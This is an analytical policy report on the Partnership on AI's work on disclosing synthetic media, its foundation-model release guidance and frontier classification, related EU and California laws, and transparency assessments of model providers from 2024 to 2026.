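PAI published the first 11 case studies in March 2024. The ten launch supporters wrote one each, and PAI wrote one about elections. In *From Principles to Practices*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) drew seven recommendations from the case studies. They recommended that builders and creators moderate content instead of leaving this to platforms, and that they add indirect disclosure. They also recommended that organisations document difficult decisions, label creative work in ways that suit it, and help the public understand synthetic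 media. The last two recommendations were to seek consent when using a real person's likeness and, for satire, to consider how powerful or public the person is.

The most useful cases described particular decisions. The BBC replaced the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous to protect their identities, and told viewers through narration and captions. CBC considered using AI to hide a news source's identity but decided against it, partly because its audience was not familiar enough with the technology. It was also dissatisfied with how little responsibility the software provider took. Both public broadcasters' decisions are compatible with the framework.

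Consent was harder to handle when the person depicted could not give it. D-ID, a video company, recreated victims of domestic violence for a campaign. It asked the families of those who had died for permission and let them help write the scripts. WITNESS suggested contacting relatives when someone is dead or missing, but argued that consent should not be mandatory in every case.

Three companies described problems with labels. Respeecher, which clones voices, said that announcing a synthetic voice could spoil a film or game. OpenAI worried that policymakers and the public would place too much confidence in signals showing where an image came from. Adobe said that minor AI edits would soon be so common that a label, or its absence, might mislead people about whether an image was authentic.

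TikTok said that it could label AI-generated media better if more companies added watermarks or metadata to their models' output. The dating app Bumble said that C2PA's standard would work reliably only with support across the industry.

By the end of 2024, 16 organisations, including Meta and Microsoft, had reported to PAI. One of the later cases, Thorn's *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, identified a harm that labels do little to prevent. A label can correct a false belief, but child sexual abuse material harms people whether or not viewers know that AI made it.

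All of these organisations were describing their own conduct. They chose the subject and how much to reveal, and some wrote about general policy instead of a specific decision. Leibowicz and Cardona said PAI had pressed the organisations for more detail, and accepted that companies often promote voluntary rules to delay regulation. They argued that the yearly case study still added some accountability, because PAI could insist on a report even though it could not force anyone to follow the guidance.

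The case studies record some changes in products. OpenAI, for example, added C2PA metadata to images from its DALL·E model in 2024, after it joined the framework. But OpenAI had other reasons, including elections that year and pressure from governments. Adobe had also helped start the work on C2PA well before the framework existed. It is difficult to tell which changes PAI caused and which ones companies would have made anyway.

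### What participants thought

Leibowicz's *Regulating Reality* adds interviews with 23 people. Thirteen came from organisations that had taken part in the detection challenge or the framework: seven from industry, three from civil society and three from the media. The other ten were policymakers who had taken part in neither project, six in North America and four in Europe.

Ten of the 23 thought that synthetic media did more harm than good, and eight would not give an overall judgment. Most supported disclosure despite its weaknesses, but were less happy with labels that only state whether AI was involved, because people can use AI for a harmless colour correction or make a damaging fake without it. Several wanted labels to explain who made an image and how it had been changed. But audiences often just want to know whether an image is real, and companies are reluctant to make that judgment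 for them.

Many interviewees thought voluntary norms could prepare the ground for regulation but could not replace it. One person from industry who had worked on such commitments called them "not effective at motivating action of any kind". A participant from civil society said PAI was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but thought it had just enough distance from the company to be useful. This participant also thought PAI had a reason not to favour industry too much, because it would lose its purpose if it did.

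Leibowicz had worked at PAI since its beginning, led both of the projects she studied and knew several of the interviewees professionally, so she was not an independent observer. She disclosed all this, and said that she did the research for her Oxford doctorate in her own time and without editorial control by PAI. She gave priority to people who had taken part in both projects, and some declined because of restrictions from their employers. This probably made the sample more favourable to PAI than a random one. The criticisms are more convincing because they came from people who had chosen to work with PAI and were speaking to one of its staff.

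### Disclosure duties in law

Some of what PAI asked companies to do voluntarily is now law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must tell the audience that they have done so, though the duty is lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work. As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026.

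California's AI Transparency Act, also from 2024, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and supply a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from 2027. Companies that break either law can be fined. Both laws distinguish between direct and indirect disclosure much as PAI does, although this alone does not show that PAI influenced them.

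## Guidance for releasing foundation models and checks on whether companies follow it, 2023–2026

After its work on labelling AI-generated content, PAI turned to the release of AI systems. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and usable as the basis for many different applications. A model provider is an organisation that trains such a model and makes it available to others. In 2021, PAI had published norms for releasing AI research, and it says Meta cited them a year later when it released its OPT-175B language model.

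In October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety, PAI issued its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* and invited comments until 15 January 2024. More than 40 institutions, including model providers, universities and civil society groups, had taken part in the work.

### How the guidance works

The guidance is an online tool. A provider picks which of three types of model it has and how it plans to release it, and the website displays the practices that apply.

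| Model type | Main features | PAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized Narrow Purpose | Built for one narrow task, with little potential for harm elsewhere | Music generators |
| Advanced Narrow and General Purpose | Produces realistic synthetic content, could help with serious misuse or works in many settings | GPT-4, Claude, Llama, voice impersonation |
| Paradigm-shifting or Frontier | Significantly more capable than the current state of the art | "Extremely large multimodal models" |

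The four release types differ in who gets access. In an open release, anyone can obtain the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can run or alter the model. In a restricted release, the provider keeps the weights and lets people use the model through its website or programming interface. Closed development limits access to staff and a few outside testers. A research release demonstrates a technique, and the model would need much more work before commercial use.

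PAI wrote 22 guidelines: five for research and development, six for the period before release, four for the period after it and seven on the model's effects on society. Most have baseline practices, which are the suggested minimum, and recommended practices that go further. For example, the baseline practice before developing a frontier model is to write a "pre-systems card" describing the provider's planned tests. PAI also recommends a written safety case, which explains why the model is safe enough to develop.

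Partnership on AI's tool gives a company that wants to release the weights of a music generator, for example, ten of the 22 guidelines. It provides no list for releasing the weights of a frontier model. Instead, Partnership on AI advises the company to start with a staged rollout and restricted access, and says open release may become viable later if the company can demonstrate adequate safeguards. Until then, the company would follow the advice for restricted frontier models, which includes all 22 guidelines.

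| Stage | Music generator with open weights | Frontier model with restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Look for new risks, test security and set up risk management | Also write a pre-systems card, and test the model at a smaller scale first |
| Before release | Test safety internally, publish the model's "key ingredients", write instructions for other developers and add safeguards | Also give outside evaluators access, and commission experts to attack the model |
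| After release | Consider light monitoring of public feedback | Monitor continuously, report incidents, set rules for withdrawing the model and help develop standards for transparency reports |
| Effects on society | Pay data workers above the local living wage and provide feedback channels | Also assess human rights, environmental and severe labour market risks, disclose synthetic content and support outside inspection |

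The difference is large because open release is irreversible. A company can cut off access to a restricted model, but it cannot shut down systems that others build with downloaded weights. However, PAI did not define adequate safeguards or name anyone to judge them, so the provider decides when a frontier model is ready for open release.

### Which models count as frontier

PAI defines a frontier model by comparison with the current state of the art. A model that starts far ahead of its rivals therefore drops out of the category once they catch up, even though it can do as much harm as before. Its provider could then release the weights without going against PAI's advice on frontier models. In 2023 PAI placed GPT-4, Claude and Llama in the middle category, so its strictest advice did not apply to any product it named.

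A fixed threshold would have problems too. The European Union bases its threshold on the computing power used to train a model, which PAI considers an imprecise measure of risk. A moving definition also gives providers and governments time to learn how to manage a capability before it becomes ordinary, but the guidance includes no check that they have done so before a model leaves the category.

One of PAI's criteria classifies a model as frontier if its provider lets it carry out commands or act in the real world through a released interface or application. This describes most AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. Under the online tool, meeting any one criterion is enough, so a small agent that books flights would count as frontier even if hundreds of models were more capable. On this reading, a company that wanted to release the agent's weights should restrict access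 first. But a company that published only the weights, with no interface for taking actions, could avoid the criterion, even though other developers could still turn the model into an agent.

In November 2024 Partnership on AI (PAI) published a checklist with a slightly different test. It named "agentic AI" and said a model could be frontier if it met "at least some" of the criteria. PAI didn't specify how many, and the online tool still uses "any". If "some" means two or more, an ordinary agent no longer qualifies as frontier. Two companies could therefore both say they had followed PAI, even if they classified the same agent differently and got very different advice.

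### The 2024 revisions

Many of the comments on the 2023 text concerned organisations other than model providers. Some companies adapt open models, others host them or build products with them, and all of them affect how safe the models are. PAI published recommendations on open models in 2024, with 15 ways to reduce risk. In November it added checklists for three situations, which it described in Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*:

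- Frontier models with restricted access, where the provider has the most extensive duties.
- Advanced models with open weights, where several organisations share the work.
- Closed frontier models, which a company builds into its own products without releasing them separately.

The checklist for open models assigns each measure to particular types of organisation. Providers should remove child sexual abuse material from training data and test whether others could disable the model's safety features. Hosting services should have a process for handling reports of abusive models, and application developers should add filters suited to their products.

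The Partnership on AI acknowledged that many of these measures were weak. Nobody could build a watermark into the weights of a language model, and users of an open model could run it without one. Licences that prohibit harmful uses are hard to enforce, conflict with open-source norms and might push users towards less restricted models. Checking models before upload could slow down developers who release frequent updates. The checklist usefully describes what each organisation can do, but a company could follow all of it and still fail to prevent misuse.

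### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI, its name for foundation models. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission, drafting began on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. PAI contributed to all four working groups and commented in writing on several drafts. It advised the drafters to revise the code regularly, tailor it to different models and releases, and include organisations other than model providers.

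The Commission and the EU's AI Board approved the code just before the Act's rules on general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2025. Every provider that follows the code must document its models. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

PAI said in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that the final code reflected most of its recommendations, but it did not list them. Other participants probably made many of the same requests. The code treats powerful models more strictly, as PAI had advised, but the AI Act already required this. The code's duties fall mainly on model providers, although PAI had wanted a wider approach.

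PAI was also not fully satisfied with the disclosure rules. Providers must give information to regulators and to developers who use their models, but the code only encourages them to consider what they could tell the public. PAI asked for later versions to include more guidance on public disclosure and more detail on outside evaluations and legal protection for the people who conduct them.

### The 2025 progress report

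When PAI published the guidance, it planned to publish yearly case examples or analysis of how providers applied it. In 2025 it published the first of a series of progress reports, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Pratt and Tanjaya. The report covered only a small part of the guidance, on what the public can learn about a model's effects after its release. Pratt and Tanjaya thought providers had made good progress in documenting models before release, but had paid much less attention to what happened afterwards.

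Pratt and Tanjaya divided this subject into four practices: sharing information on how people use models, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and violations of the provider's rules, and sharing user feedback. They split these into 18 processes and looked for evidence of each at 12 providers of American and European models. They rated 17 of the processes by how many providers had adopted them by November 2024. They did not rate the other process, user surveys, because model providers may not be the best organisations to conduct them.

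| Level of adoption | Providers | Processes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | Systematically reporting incidents to a third party; giving trusted outsiders tools to analyse activity logs |
| Low | 1–3, or partial adoption only | 8 | Publishing usage statistics; reporting environmental effects; publishing summaries of incidents |
| Medium | 4–6 | 4 | Monitoring for incidents; giving outside researchers access |
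| High | 7–12 | 2 | Explaining how users can give feedback; disclosing resources for work on social effects |

Companies were better at collecting information than at sharing it. Several monitored their models for incidents, for example, but few published what they found. Pratt and Tanjaya saw significant progress only where companies had a business reason to act, as when they collected feedback that they could use to train models. Pratt and Tanjaya praised Anthropic, which is not a Partner, for its early reports on how people used its Claude models.

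Outsiders can check the ratings because PAI published the supporting evidence in a spreadsheet. But the ratings measured only whether a provider had adopted a process, not how well it did so. A low rating could also mean that the process was impractical, particularly for open models, whose providers often can't see how people use them. A high rating would not show that PAI's guidance had caused a company to act.

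Writing for the Partnership on AI, which mainly produces voluntary norms, Pratt and Tanjaya concluded that governments might need to make rules where companies' incentives conflicted with the public interest. They wanted governments to commit money and staff to monitoring foundation models by September 2025 and to develop plans for tracking incidents by March 2026. According to the Partnership's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), a NIST report cited their work.

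### The 2026 report

PAI published a second assessment in April 2026, again by Pratt and Tanjaya. They kept the four practices, increased the number of processes to 19 and reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the 13 providers: Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek were new, and BigCode and Inflection were no longer included.

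The summary of the Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* rates the progress of "practice leaders" and of the rest of the field between 2025 and 2026.

| Practice | Leaders' progress | Other providers' progress |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Supporting and sharing research on social effects | Moderate | Moderate |
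| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

PAI's web page rates the other providers' progress on usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. The lower rating fits slightly better with PAI's conclusion that most of the field often lags, but the leaders are ahead on this practice under either rating. The ratings describe change over a year, and a provider could make moderate progress and still publish very little, so they are not comparable with the levels of adoption in the 2025 report.

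PAI found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material, for example, but the extent of other misuse is unknown. They collect feedback on security risks more readily than on wider safety problems, and their methods for measuring environmental effects differ. Some have warned about risks to entry-level workers, but none has published research on the abuse of workers in its own supply chain, even though PAI issued advice on data workers in 2021.

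Six of the 13 providers that PAI assessed had a director on its board in late 2025, so PAI was judging some of the companies that help govern it. Its findings were unflattering to the industry as a whole, but the summary does not give scores for individual companies, so it puts little pressure on any one of them.

### Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton publish a transparency score for each company. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses 100 indicators, including some on training data, the model itself and its effects after release. It covers 13 companies, nine of which were also in PAI's 2026 report.

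The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, though the index's website puts the 2025 average at 41. The researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025, raising the standard for some and adding others, so the two averages do not measure quite the same thing. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI also entered the index that year, with scores between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so their addition accounts for about half of the fall.

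There is still good evidence of a decline at some companies. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's fell by 37 points, much larger drops than at most other companies. Companies also became less willing to submit transparency reports, with 74 per cent of those the researchers contacted agreeing in 2024 but only 30 per cent in 2025.

The progress PAI reported is compatible with this. PAI looked only at what companies disclosed about a model's effects after release, and most had started from almost nothing. Stanford's index also covers subjects on which companies once disclosed more. A company can publish new statistics on how people use its model while it stops revealing how it built the model.

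Stanford's results also cover a part of the guidance that PAI's progress reports leave out. PAI asks providers to publish a list of a model's key ingredients, which can include its computing power, size and architecture. Amazon, Google and OpenAI, all PAI Partners, scored zero on Stanford's indicators for basic information about the model. These scores show that large Partners can keep secret much of what PAI encourages them to publish. They don't prove that the companies broke the guidance, because PAI's wording gives companies some freedom over what to include and, for frontier models, allows them to withhold information that could cause harm. IBM, one of PAI's founders, scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, so membership alone is a poor predictor of how open a company will be.

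### Plans for measuring progress

On 6 July 2026, during a United Nations meeting on AI governance, Partnership on AI (2026) announced the Global AI Progress Hub, a broader attempt to check whether organisations keep their promises. The Hub will be a public website where organisations record what they are doing to make AI trustworthy, and the progress and effects of that work. PAI will manage it, starting with contributions from its Partners, and plans to open it to the public in spring 2027. An annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will then assess whether the actions recorded in the Hub have produced results.

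Rebecca Finlay, PAI's chief executive, said the field had plenty of principles but lacked "proof". The Hub will supply proof only if somebody checks the entries, and PAI did not say in its announcement who will check them. Without checks, organisations will be describing their own conduct, as they did in the case studies on synthetic media.

PAI calls the annual report independent. A working group with members from inside and outside PAI's community will guide the report's method and editorial direction. PAI has not said how many members will come from each, or whether the group can overrule PAI's staff. Partners will supply much of the early information and some of the money. The outside members could make the report more credible, but PAI and its Partners will be involved in every stage.

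The two projects belong to a strategic plan for 2027–2031, which has five priorities and focuses on trust among the organisations that build, supply and use AI. The plan also gives more attention to human connection, well-being and sharing AI's economic benefits. PAI has already begun work on AI's psychological effects. It held a workshop on AI and human connection in 2026, and in June it published an analysis by Claire Leibowicz and Emily Saltz of how AI companies handle suicide and self-harm, according to PAI's *Resource Library*. PAI also published three reports on AI agents in September 2025, covering how to detect failures in real time, existing legal and policy tools, and how to prepare for governing agents.
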